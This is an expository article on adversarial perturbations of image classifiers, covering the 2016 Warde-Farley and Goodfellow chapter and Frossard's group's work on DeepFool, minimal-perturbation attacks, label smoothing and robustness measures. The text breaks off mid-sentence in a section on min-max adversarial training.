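# "Adversarial Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks" (2016) and Pascal Frossard's Work on the Same Subject

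## The 2016 chapter, its authors and Frossard's own account

"Adversarial Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks" is a book chapter by David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow. It is about small, deliberate changes to an input that make a neural network give a wrong answer. It is chapter 11 of *Perturbations, Optimization, and Statistics*, which Hazan, Papandreou and Tarlow (2016) edited for MIT Press.

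Pascal Frossard, a professor at EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, works on the same subject, but neither he nor his co-authors Alhussein Fawzi and Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli wrote the chapter. The table of contents in Hazan and colleagues' 2023 paperback lists none of the three, and Frossard's page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists no such chapter among his publications of 2015 and 2016. Frossard's group gave its own account in papers from 2015 on, which Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017) brought together in a survey, *The Robustness of Deep Networks*.

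Both groups study classifiers, which are functions that assign one label, such as "whale" or "turtle", to each input, here usually an image. An image with d pixel values is a point in d-dimensional space, and the classifier divides that space into regions with different labels. The decision boundary is the set of points where the label changes. To fool the classifier, an attacker tries to find a small perturbation that moves the image across this boundary.

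Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ2 norm is the perturbation's Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. One perturbation can be larger than another in ℓ2 but much smaller in ℓ∞. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing every value by 0.01 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 3.9 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01, while changing a single value from 0 to 1 makes both norms 1.

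Interest in the subject grew rapidly from 2013, when Christian Szegedy, Goodfellow and five colleagues found that changes too slight for a person to notice could make image networks mislabel pictures. They used the network's gradients, which give the effect of each pixel on the output, to push an ordinary image towards a wrong label of their choice. They named the results "adversarial examples". Goodfellow (2018) describes the discovery as concurrent with work by Battista Biggio and colleagues, who published earlier in 2013, and says his first written record of Szegedy's work is a 2012 e-mail from Yoshua Bengio. Researchers had deliberately fooled spam filters in 2004, but Szegedy's team showed that the change to the input could be invisible.

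### What the chapter contains

The chapter runs from page 311 to page 342. About 17 of those pages cover adversarial examples, and about one covers adversarial training, which later became the standard defence. It trains a network on adversarially perturbed inputs to make it more robust. Another eight pages, a quarter of the chapter, cover generative adversarial networks, a method of Goodfellow's in which one network produces artificial data and another is trained to distinguish it from real data.

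MIT Press keeps the book's text behind a login. Beyond the list of headings, the public evidence about the chapter's content comes from later papers that cite it and from Goodfellow (2016), *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, a lecture at Berkeley on 5 October 2016 whose sources include the chapter. The slides do not mark which parts come from the chapter, so they indicate Goodfellow's views that autumn but cannot replace the text.

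Researchers cite the chapter for, among other things, the "church window" plot. The plot shows a plane with the original image at its centre. The horizontal axis runs in the adversarial direction, the vertical axis runs at right angles to it, and the colour of each point shows the label the network assigns there. The patches of colour look a bit like stained glass. *DeepAdversaries* (2021), a study of galaxy images, attributes this layout to Warde-Farley and Goodfellow and modifies it by using two perturbation directions of its own. *Controlling Over-generalization and its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection* (2018) shows four plots for each adversarial direction, each with a different random perpendicular axis.

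Goodfellow's lecture included maps of this sort, made with Warde-Farley and Nicolas Papernot. He set them beside maps along random directions, with the caption "Adversarial examples are not noise". The maps are limited because each shows only a flat slice through a space of thousands of dimensions. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) criticize the whole line of work, including the chapter, for examining only one or two dimensions of the boundary at a time.

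### Label smoothing

Researchers also cite the chapter for a defence called label smoothing. A network normally trains on "one-hot" labels, with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. Label smoothing replaces these with less extreme values. In the version that *PixelDefend* (2017) gives, the correct class gets 1 − ε and each of the other N − 1 classes gets ε/(N − 1). With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the correct class gets 0.9 and each wrong class gets about 0.011.

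Label smoothing already existed as a way to stop networks from overfitting. In *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019), Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues credit Warde-Farley and Goodfellow with first observing that it also boosts adversarial robustness. They say the chapter used it as a less computationally demanding replacement for defensive distillation, which trains one network on the softened outputs of another. Label smoothing appeals mostly because it is fast. Adversarial training against strong attacks can take 10 to 100 times as long as ordinary training, whereas label smoothing needs no adversarial examples. IBM's open-source *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) included it as a defence, on the reasoning that it might shrink the gradients an attacker exploits.

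Does it work? Shafahi and colleagues offer a useful formula for thinking about this. Let z be the network's raw score for a class, before it converts scores to probabilities. If the scores respond roughly linearly to small changes, the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that moves an image from its correct class y to another class k is about

ε ≈ (z_y − z_k) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_k‖₁

The numerator is the correct class's lead. The denominator adds up the absolute differences between the two gradients and measures how fast an attacker can reduce that lead. Label smoothing penalises big leads, so it shrinks the numerator and helps only if the denominator shrinks proportionally more. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the denominator didn't shrink enough, and smoothing alone slightly reduced robustness. When the researchers also added random Gaussian noise to the training images, the denominator fell sharply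 and robustness rose. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, networks regularised this way kept about 50% accuracy under iterative attacks with full access to the network, against about 47% for adversarial training.

Other early results were more favourable to smoothing on its own. Goibert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, found that it generally improved robustness against four common attacks, across several datasets and types of network. But all four attacks search with the network's gradients, so a defence can hinder them by making the gradients less useful, without making the network more robust by moving the decision boundary further from the images.

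Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, ran the tests that distinguish between the two. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with very heavy label smoothing and attacked it with ℓ∞ perturbations of at most 8/255. Their baseline attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps along the sign of the gradient and brings the perturbation back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it. The figures below are robust accuracy, the share of images still labelled correctly under attack.

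| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| MultiTargeted (restarts with different target classes) | 25.02% | 50.34% |
| Auto-PGD (adjusts its own step size) | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| ODI (restarts from more varied starting points) | 0.15% | 49.13% |
| PGD examples made on an ordinary network | 8.15% | 85.15% |

In the first row, label smoothing beats adversarial training by a wide margin. Under stronger attacks, its robustness almost disappears, while the adversarially trained network's barely changes. The last row is the most damaging to label smoothing, because adversarial examples made on a different network, without using the smoothed network's gradients, still fooled the smoothed network more than nine times in ten. PGD had therefore failed to find adversarial examples that existed.

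Fu and colleagues conclude that label smoothing brings no "real robustness", and these numbers support that conclusion. They did not test label smoothing combined with Gaussian noise, so they have not refuted Shafahi's 50% for that combination. But Shafahi's figure came from the older type of iterative attack, which greatly overstated the robustness of plain smoothing, so it is doubtful until someone repeats the measurement with stronger attacks.

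### Are networks too linear?

Goodfellow also had an explanation for why adversarial examples exist, "excessive linearity". He, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy had hypothesised in *Explaining and Harnessing* (2014) that neural networks are "too linear to resist linear adversarial perturbation". In his lecture, Goodfellow compared this with a rival explanation, overfitting, in which a complicated network draws a contorted boundary and pockets of wrong labels end up next to the training images.

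The argument starts from a truly linear model, and lecture notes from CSAIL, MIT's computer science laboratory, give the arithmetic. Let the score be f(x) = w·x, with one weight for each pixel value. An attacker who may change each value by at most ε raises the score the most by moving every value by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. The score then changes by ε‖w‖₁, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel value changes by more than ε.

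If the weights on the 150,528 pixel values from before average 0.01 in absolute size and ε is 1/255, one step in an ordinary 8-bit image, the score shifts by about 5.9. In a simple two-class logistic model, that multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by more than 350, even though nobody could see the change in the image.

Deep networks are not linear models, but Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy pointed out that engineers build them to behave in very linear ways, because linear parts are easier to train. The most common unit, the rectified linear unit, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, which makes the whole network a patchwork of linear pieces. Even the curved sigmoid units in older designs operate mostly in the nearly straight part of the curve.

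If this hypothesis is right, a crude attack should work well, and the fast gradient sign method does. It takes the gradient of the network's training loss at the image, keeps only the signs, and shifts each pixel value by ε in the direction of its sign. For a linear classifier, this single step is the best possible ℓ∞ attack. Fawzi and colleagues describe the method's success on deep networks as the evidence for the hypothesis.

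Fawzi and colleagues were not convinced by the linearity hypothesis, and their survey reports two challenges to it from other researchers. One group had shown that the hypothesis cannot explain some adversarial perturbations. Another had proposed that the cause is instead a decision boundary tilted relative to the thin sheet of the space on which natural images lie, so that a short step off the sheet crosses the boundary.

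The survey then adds its own argument that a flat decision boundary does not imply a linear function. Experiments had found that decision boundaries near natural images look nearly flat in most directions, though they curve strongly in a few. This flatness does not prove the linearity hypothesis, because the boundary is only the set of points where two class scores are equal, and the scores can vary nonlinearly elsewhere. For example, if the linear function w·x is multiplied by any function that is always positive, the product is zero exactly where w·x is zero. Its boundary is therefore flat, but the product can be highly nonlinear.

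More recent measurements count against one version of the hypothesis. Fawzi and colleagues interpret it to mean that excessive linearity produces boundaries with very little curvature, which helps explain why networks are so unstable. If so, more robust networks should have more curved boundaries. But when Paiton and colleagues measured curvature on CIFAR-10 networks, they found that adversarial training moved the boundary further from the images and also made it flatter. Flat boundaries therefore don't seem to be the cause of the instability. The arithmetic for linear models is still correct, and a network can still be vulnerable because many tiny changes add up.

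Goodfellow's own lecture also lists decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers as vulnerable, and neither responds linearly to its input. Linearity therefore cannot fully explain adversarial examples, though it may explain a good deal about neural networks.

### Frossard's laboratory and its papers

Frossard came to the problem from signal processing. *Universal adversarial perturbations*, a catalogue page from EPFL's Center for Digital Trust (C4DT), lists image processing, graph signal processing and machine learning as the main fields of his Signal Processing Laboratory (LTS4). Much of his work in 2015 and 2016 was about video streaming, image compression and signals on graphs, and a few papers were about robustness.

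That cluster of papers predates the MIT Press book, according to dblp's dates. Alhussein Fawzi, Omar Fawzi and Frossard posted "Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations" in February 2015, and the journal version appeared in 2018. DeepFool, a method for estimating the smallest perturbation that changes a label, appeared as a preprint in November 2015 and at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2016. "Robustness of classifiers: from adversarial to random noise", which relates the effects of random perturbations to those of worst-case ones, came out in August 2016 and appeared at the machine learning conference NIPS that year.

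In October 2016 Frossard's group posted a paper on universal perturbations, each of which changes the label a network gives to most images. The survey appeared in *IEEE Signal Processing Magazine* in November 2017. The two lines of work therefore overlapped in time, and Frossard's group built on the attack from Goodfellow's work and disputed its explanation of adversarial perturbations.

Part of the group's motive was curiosity about geometry. If a tiny perturbation changes an image's label, the image must lie very close to the decision boundary, so measuring robustness is also a way to explore that boundary, which nobody can look at directly. The survey also raises practical concerns about deployment. A self-driving car has to recognise other cars, traffic signs and pedestrians despite clutter, partial obstruction and possibly deliberate attacks. Medical imaging systems need to stay accurate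 on scans that are less clean than the data researchers tested them on. Fawzi and colleagues also point to face recognition, where other researchers had fooled a network with a pair of eyeglass frames.

Their remaining worry is that an attacker may need to know little about the network. Computing an adversarial perturbation for a particular image normally requires full knowledge of the network, but a universal perturbation requires much less. The group found that one fixed, nearly invisible pattern could change a network's label on close to 80% of new images, and that a pattern computed for one network was very likely to fool others too. An attacker could therefore compute the pattern in advance on a different network and apply it to any image.

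Goodfellow's lecture had raised the same concern by describing another method, in which an attacker trains a substitute model to mimic the target, builds adversarial examples against the substitute, and sends them to the real system. His examples of fooled systems included classifiers trained through the online services of MetaMind, Amazon and Google.

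## The smallest perturbation that changes a label

Frossard's group measures how easy an image is to attack by its distance from the nearest point with a different label. The minimal adversarial perturbation of an image x is the smallest change r that gives x + r a different label from x:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to label(x + r) ≠ label(x)

In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) define the robustness of the classifier at x as the length of the smallest r, measured in the ℓ2 norm. They compare the new label with the classifier's original label, whether or not that label was right. Some later papers compare it with the true label instead, so an image that the network already misclassifies needs no perturbation.

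Many attacks, including PGD, instead search for the most damaging perturbation within a fixed limit ε. If such an attack succeeds, the smallest perturbation that changes the label is no larger than ε, but it could be much smaller. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) point out in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that the fixed-limit problem is also easier. An algorithm can enforce a size limit by scaling back any perturbation that exceeds it, but no equally simple method enforces a change of label.

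A targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong label, which usually takes a larger change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, measured the difference on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The average ℓ2 change in their attack was 0.32 when any wrong label was acceptable, 0.96 for a random target and 2.22 for the hardest target they tried.

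Under ℓ2, the length of the minimal perturbation is the distance from the image to the decision boundary, and the perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) uses these two properties to test attacks. If the perturbation met the boundary at a slant, the attacker could move its endpoint along the boundary and get closer to the image. This assumes that the boundary is smooth at that point and that no pixel value has hit its upper or lower limit. A right angle alone doesn't prove that a perturbation is minimal, because another part of the boundary may be closer.

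### A linear example

For a two-class linear classifier, there is an exact formula. Let the score be f(x) = w·x + b, and let the label depend on whether the score is positive or negative. A perturbation r changes the score by w·r, so reaching the boundary requires w·r = −f(x). A perturbation of a given length changes the score most when it points along w or directly against it. The shortest r is therefore a multiple of w, and solving for the multiple gives

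r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

Its length is |f(x)| / ‖w‖.

If w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), the score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20 and ‖w‖² is 25, so r = −0.8 × (3, 4) = (−2.4, −3.2), which has length 4. The new point, (0.6, 0.8), has a score of 0, so any further step in the same direction changes the label.

In ℓ∞, lowering both coordinates by ε reduces the score by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε, so the attacker reaches the boundary at ε = 20/7, or about 2.86. No perturbation with a smaller ℓ∞ norm reaches it, because changing each coordinate by at most ε lowers the score by at most 7ε. The ℓ2 solution has a larger ℓ∞ norm, since it changes the second coordinate by 3.2, but its Euclidean length is 4, slightly less than the ℓ∞ solution's length of about 4.04.

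The fast gradient sign method applies this ℓ∞ solution to deep networks, with r = ε · sign(∇J) for a training loss J. The attacker chooses ε in advance, so the method doesn't search for the smallest perturbation. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used it to make one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the test digits.

### How DeepFool works

A deep network has no such formula, because its gradients change from point to point. DeepFool treats the network as linear at each step. Let f_k be the network's score for class k, and let y be the original label.

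1. At the current point, compute the gap f_k − f_y for every other class k, and the gradient of that gap, w_k = ∇f_k − ∇f_y.
2. Pretend that each gap is linear. The boundary with class k is then flat, and its distance is |f_k − f_y| / ‖w_k‖₂.
3. Pick the class with the nearest boundary and step straight to it, by |f_k − f_y| w_k / ‖w_k‖₂².
4. If the label is still y, repeat from the new point. If it has changed, add up all the steps to get r.

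The nearest boundary may not be the one with the runner-up class. Suppose a network's score for "whale" is 2 points above "seal" and 6 points above "turtle". If the gradient of the whale-seal gap has length 0.5 and that of the whale-turtle gap has length 3, the estimated distances to the boundaries are 4 and 2, so DeepFool moves the image toward "turtle".

In practice the steps often end on the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 to push the input across. For ℓ∞, they replace ‖w_k‖₂ in step 2 with ‖w_k‖₁ and step along the signs of w_k. The distance estimate is then the same formula that Shafahi and colleagues later applied to label smoothing.

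With two classes, DeepFool is a version of Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. It is fast, typically needing fewer than three steps, but its inventors acknowledge that it is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation. Each step is the shortest one from where the last ended, which doesn't guarantee that the steps together take the shortest route from the original image.

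The older method came from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They wanted the smallest r that produces a chosen label l, but the exact problem was too hard, so they minimised a weighted sum instead:

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

The first term penalises large perturbations, and the second penalises failure to reach label l. They searched for a suitable c and solved the problem with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm, while keeping pixel values between 0 and 1. This method would give the exact answer if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped), but a neural network's loss generally isn't. The method is also slow because each new value of c requires another optimisation.

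On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image, compared with more than 50 seconds for the method of Szegedy and colleagues and 0.18 seconds for the fast gradient sign method. DeepFool's perturbations were slightly smaller than those of the slowest method and about a fifth the size of those of the fastest.

The comparison with the fast method isn't entirely fair. Its inventors designed it for ℓ∞, not ℓ2. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also used a single ε for each dataset and network, large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images, so most images got a larger perturbation than necessary. When they measured in ℓ∞, DeepFool's perturbations were still smaller, but by a factor of about two to three.

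### Weak searches and stronger attacks

The size of any perturbation that changes the label is an upper bound on the minimum, since the decision boundary is at least that close and may be closer. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) uses adversarial examples as upper bounds in this way. A poor search can make a network look more robust than it is, as PGD did with label smoothing.

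The same thing happened with defensive distillation. It had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then fooled distilled networks on every image they tried. Like Szegedy's team, they minimise a weighted sum, in this case

‖r‖₂² + c · max(best other score − target score, 0)

The second term falls to zero once the target class's raw score reaches the highest raw score among the other classes. Raw scores change more evenly than the network's probabilities, which barely change near a confidently classified image and then change steeply further out. If the term used probabilities, no single c would keep the two terms in balance. Carlini and Wagner find c by repeated search and can restart from several random points to avoid getting stuck at a poor solution.

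Their average ℓ2 perturbations were smaller than DeepFool's: 1.36 against 2.11 on MNIST, 0.17 against 0.85 on CIFAR-10, and 0.32 against 0.91 on ImageNet. The attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones.

Rony and colleagues found a much narrower gap than Carlini and Wagner had on a CIFAR-10 network of the same design, with DeepFool's perturbations measuring 0.18 against 0.15. On ImageNet, DeepFool's perturbations were smaller, at 0.38 against 0.47. Differences in the code may explain part of the disagreement, because Carlini and Wagner wrote their own version of DeepFool, while Rony and colleagues used one from a software library.

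DeepFool's weakness matters more on adversarially trained networks. Rony and colleagues compared two such networks on MNIST. DeepFool found average perturbations of 4.96 for the first and 3.94 for the second, which suggested that the first was more robust. When the researchers took the smallest perturbation that any of three attacks found for each image, the averages fell to 1.69 and 2.45. DeepFool had overestimated both networks' robustness and ranked them in the wrong order.

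Their own attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), avoids the search for c. It keeps the perturbed image on a sphere around the original. The sphere shrinks by 5% if the perturbed image fools the network and grows by 5% otherwise. Each time, the attack also takes a gradient step to find a better direction. On MNIST, DDN came within 5% of Carlini and Wagner's result with 100 gradient computations instead of about 54,000. Pintor (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, introduced FMN, which also adapts the size limit as it goes and works in several norms, including ℓ∞.

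Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that DeepFool's perturbations on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 could typically be shortened by about 10% and still change the label, so they had overshot the boundary. The direction was further off, with an average cosine of 0.14 between the perturbation and the perpendicular to the boundary. A minimal perturbation would have a cosine of 1. The measured value corresponds to an angle of about 82 degrees, so the perturbations ran almost along the boundary.

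Their fix, SuperDeepFool, runs DeepFool until the label changes, finds the direction perpendicular to the boundary at that point, and keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along it. If the shortened perturbation no longer fools the network, SuperDeepFool repeats the process. This raised the cosine to 0.72, which is much better, but the perturbation is still far from perpendicular to the boundary. The table gives their results for ResNet-50, a larger network, on ImageNet. Sizes are median ℓ2 norms, and cost is the average number of gradient computations per image.

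| Attack | Size, ordinary network | Cost | Size, adversarially trained network | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.31 | 23 | 1.36 | 34 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.21 | 82,667 | 1.17 | 52,000 |
| DDN | 0.17 | 1,000 | 1.10 | 1,000 |
| FMN | 0.10 | 1,000 | 0.82 | 1,000 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 37 | 0.80 | 49 |

SuperDeepFool's advantage over FMN is mostly speed. DeepFool is meant to estimate the smallest perturbation that changes a label, but its perturbations on the ordinary network are more than three times as long as they need to be.

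### Which attacks researchers use now

Inventors of attacks usually run their own comparisons, so a common test is useful. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 passes through the network per image. A score of 100% means an attack always matched the smallest perturbation any of the attacks found. For ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, DDN and Auto-PGD shared the top score of 92.9%. Auto-PGD is a fixed-limit attack, but the researchers turned it into a minimum-norm one by searching for the smallest limit at which it succeeds.

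Two library versions of DeepFool scored 40.6% and 32.3%, among the five worst results. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so it left much of its budget unused. The team includes inventors of DDN and FMN, which both did well, but it has published its code for others to check. Code quality also made a large difference. In the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, the original version of Auto-PGD scored 90.9%, while another library's version scored about 26%.

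DDN, FMN and Auto-PGD with a search over size limits are strong choices for estimating the minimum perturbation, while AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, is a common choice when the size limit is fixed. None of the attacks in AttackBench scored 100%, so it makes sense to run several and keep the smallest perturbation for each image.

DeepFool is still in use because it is simple and takes little compute. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) uses it to measure the worst-case robustness of several defences, including adversarial training. Because DeepFool misranked the two MNIST networks, this comparison needs a check with a stronger attack.

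### What exact verification adds

Verification can give a lower bound on the size of the smallest perturbation, which attacks can't. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used Reluplex, a program that either proves that no adversarial example exists within a given distance or produces one. The search started from a perturbation found by Carlini and Wagner's attack and repeatedly narrowed the range in which the minimum could lie, until that range was at most 0.001 wide.

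They could do this only for a tiny MNIST network with 72 hidden units, and in ℓ∞ Reluplex finished only 38 of 90 searches on the ordinary network. In those 38, the average perturbation was 0.042 for the attack and 0.038 for the true minimum, so the attack was quite accurate on average. But in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the perturbation the attack found, because gradient descent had converged to the wrong point.

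The same method gave unusually solid evidence for adversarial training. In the 35 cases where Reluplex finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the average minimum perturbation from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. No future attack can overturn that result for those images and networks, but it doesn't guarantee the same gain on larger networks.

The underlying problem is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known for solving every case. Researchers have nevertheless applied verifiers to larger networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest whose benchmarks included classifiers for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two sets of small colour images. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates bounds on the network's outputs and splits the problem into smaller cases when the bounds are too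 loose.

The goal of a typical robustness task in the contest is to determine whether any perturbation of a given image within a fixed limit ε changes its label. A proof that none does at ε = 0.03 and an attack that succeeds at 0.04 would place the size of the smallest such perturbation between the two. Narrowing this range takes more runs at limits in between, any of which may time out.

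## How robustness is measured

A minimal perturbation describes a classifier at one image. Frossard's group calls its size the pointwise robustness at that image, and averages it over the data to get a single number for the whole classifier:

ρ = average of ‖r(x)‖ over inputs x

Here r(x) is the minimal perturbation of x. A larger ρ means that images lie further from the decision boundary on average.

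A more familiar measure of a classifier is its risk, the probability that it mislabels an input from the data distribution. Unlike risk, average robustness doesn't depend on the true labels, and the perturbed images that determine it may look unlike anything in the data. A classifier that labels every image "cat" has unlimited robustness, because no perturbation can change its label, but it mislabels every image that isn't of a cat.

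Average robustness, ρ, resembles the margin of a support vector machine (SVM), an older type of classifier that keeps its boundary as far as possible from the training points. But the margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest point, while ρ is an average over all the points.

### The stripes example

A classifier can have zero risk and almost no robustness. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard showed this with a toy problem in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), and the 2017 survey repeats it. Each image is a square of *d* pixels, with one stripe of 1s on a background of 0s. In the first class, the stripe is vertical and a tiny amount *a* is added to every pixel. In the second, the stripe is horizontal and *a* is subtracted from every pixel.

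A person would sort these images by the direction of the stripe. A linear classifier can sort them by adding up the pixels:

f(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_d) / √d − 1

A stripe has √d pixels, so it adds exactly 1 to the first term whether it is vertical or horizontal, and the −1 cancels it. The score then depends only on the brightness shift. It is a√d for every vertical stripe and −a√d for every horizontal one, so the classifier classifies every stripe correctly.

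The weight vector has length 1, so a√d is also the distance from each image to the boundary. For 2 by 2 images with a = 0.05, that distance is 0.1. Darkening all four pixels of a vertical-stripe image by 0.05 moves it to the boundary and leaves the stripe intact.

For the same 2 by 2 images, a quadratic classifier can use the direction instead. Let x₁ and x₂ be the left column and x₃ and x₄ the right column, both from top to bottom. The classifier is

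f(x) = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₄ = (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃)

The brightness shift cancels inside each bracket, so the score is 1 for vertical stripes and −1 for horizontal ones. The score is zero only when one bracket is zero, and the smallest perturbation that achieves this moves the values of two diagonally opposite pixels half a unit towards each other. Its length is √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71. This perturbation ruins the stripe and is seven times as long as the one that defeats the linear classifier, although both classifiers have zero risk.

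Fawzi and colleagues suggest in the survey that deep networks also rely on such "proxy concepts", which separate the classes but aren't what a person would look at. The toy problem shows that this is possible, but it isn't evidence about what any real network does.

### Limits for linear and quadratic classifiers

On the striped images, no linear classifier that labels every image correctly has a larger average distance to the boundary than the one that adds up the pixels. For such a classifier, f(x) = w·x + b, an image's distance to the boundary is f(x)/‖w‖ in the first class and −f(x)/‖w‖ in the second. When the classes are equally common, averaging these distances cancels b and leaves half of w·(m₁ − m₂)/‖w‖, where m₁ and m₂ are the mean images of the two classes. This average is at most half the distance between the means, and the pixel-adding classifier reaches that limit.

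Errors loosen the limit, because a mislabelled image can lie far from the boundary on the wrong side. For equally common classes and b = 0, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard proved that

ρ ≤ ½‖m₁ − m₂‖ + 2MR

where R is the risk and M is the greatest length an input can have. In the stripes problem both mean images are uniform grey and differ by 2a at every pixel. Half the distance between them is a√d, exactly what the pixel-adding classifier achieves.

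Their measure of how distinguishable two classes are to a linear classifier is the distance between the class means. This distance tends to be small in photographs, since objects appear in many positions and sizes and the average image is a blur. Quadratic classifiers can also use products of pairs of pixels, so the measure for them compares the average products in the two classes. It can be large even when the means are almost equal, as in the stripes problem, where the direction of the stripe determines which pixels are bright together.

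They scaled every image to length 1, then calculated both limits for two real tasks, telling handwritten 4s from 5s and telling aeroplanes from cars. The limits in the table apply to classifiers that make no errors, but the measured values come from SVMs that misclassified some test images.

| | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance to the nearest image of the other class | 0.72 | 0.39 |
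| Limit for linear classifiers | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Measured, linear SVM | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Limit for quadratic classifiers | 1.4 | 0.87 |
| Measured, quadratic SVM | 0.19 | 0.03 |

The linear limits are informative because they are far below the distances between the classes, but the quadratic limits are about twice the values in the first row, which is too high to be informative. A classifier that makes no errors must change its label somewhere between any two images of different classes, so its average robustness can't exceed the first-row values anyway.

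Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard conclude that instability comes from classifiers that are too inflexible for their task. The digit results fit this conclusion, since the most flexible SVM they trained reached 0.32. The photograph results fit it poorly, since every SVM scored between 0.03 and 0.06. A high upper limit on robustness also allows a classifier to be robust but doesn't guarantee that it is.

They proved no explicit limit for deep networks. Their general theorem requires a formula for how far an image with a given score can be from the boundary, and they left the formula for deep networks to future work. They also compared small networks with test errors of about 35%. Adding a second layer made the network clearly more robust, adding a third helped little, and widening the layers had almost no effect. Two years later, Fawzi and colleagues still called the relation between a network's flexibility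 and its robustness an open problem.

### DeepFool's measurements

The DeepFool paper divides the length of each perturbation by the length of the image before averaging, so a ρ of 0.01 means the perturbations are on average 1% as long as their images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated ρ for six networks with both DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method.

| Network | Data | Test error | ρ, DeepFool | ρ, fast gradient sign |
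|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 1% | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Fully connected | MNIST | 1.7% | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| NIN | CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 0.023 | 0.12 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 0.030 | 0.13 |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 42.6% | 0.0027 | 0.035 |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 31.3% | 0.0019 | 0.047 |

For LeNet on MNIST, the fast method's average perturbation is as long as the image. The choice of method can also reverse a ranking of networks. GoogLeNet is more robust than CaffeNet by the fast method's estimate, but DeepFool found shorter perturbations for both networks, and by its estimate CaffeNet is more robust.

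GoogLeNet is the more accurate of the two but, by DeepFool's estimate, the less robust. The same is true of NIN compared with LeNet on CIFAR-10.

The survey describes the ImageNet perturbations as "100 times smaller" than a typical image. The values in the table imply factors of about 370 for CaffeNet and 530 for GoogLeNet, which makes the survey's figure too low and the DeepFool paper's figure of 1,000 too high. The true factors are probably higher than the table implies, since DeepFool tends to overestimate the minimal perturbation.

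### Training on adversarial examples

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tried to make four of these networks more robust by fine-tuning them, which means training them a little further. They perturbed the training images once, then trained the networks for five passes through the perturbed set. With DeepFool's perturbations, ρ rose by about 50% for the MNIST networks and 40% for NIN.

Fine-tuning also improved accuracy slightly, lowering NIN's test error from 11.5% to 11.2%. Fine-tuning with fast gradient sign perturbations instead raised NIN's error to 21.2% and made the other three networks less accurate too. In some cases it even reduced robustness.

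The researchers suspected that the fast method's perturbations were too large. To check, they doubled and tripled DeepFool's perturbations before fine-tuning, and the resulting networks were less robust. An enlarged perturbation can turn a handwritten 1 into something that really looks like a 7, so the network trains on a wrong label. The experiment is good evidence that the size of the perturbations matters. But Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had used the fast method in a different training procedure and lowered their test error on MNIST from 0.94% to 0.84%, so the method isn't always harmful.

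The gains of 40% and 50% are less certain, because the researchers measured them with DeepFool, the same attack that produced the training images. In their survey, Fawzi and colleagues called this sort of fine-tuning only "mildly effective" against newly computed perturbations.

Min-max training deals with part of the problem by computing new perturbations as the network changes. It looks for network parameters θ that solve

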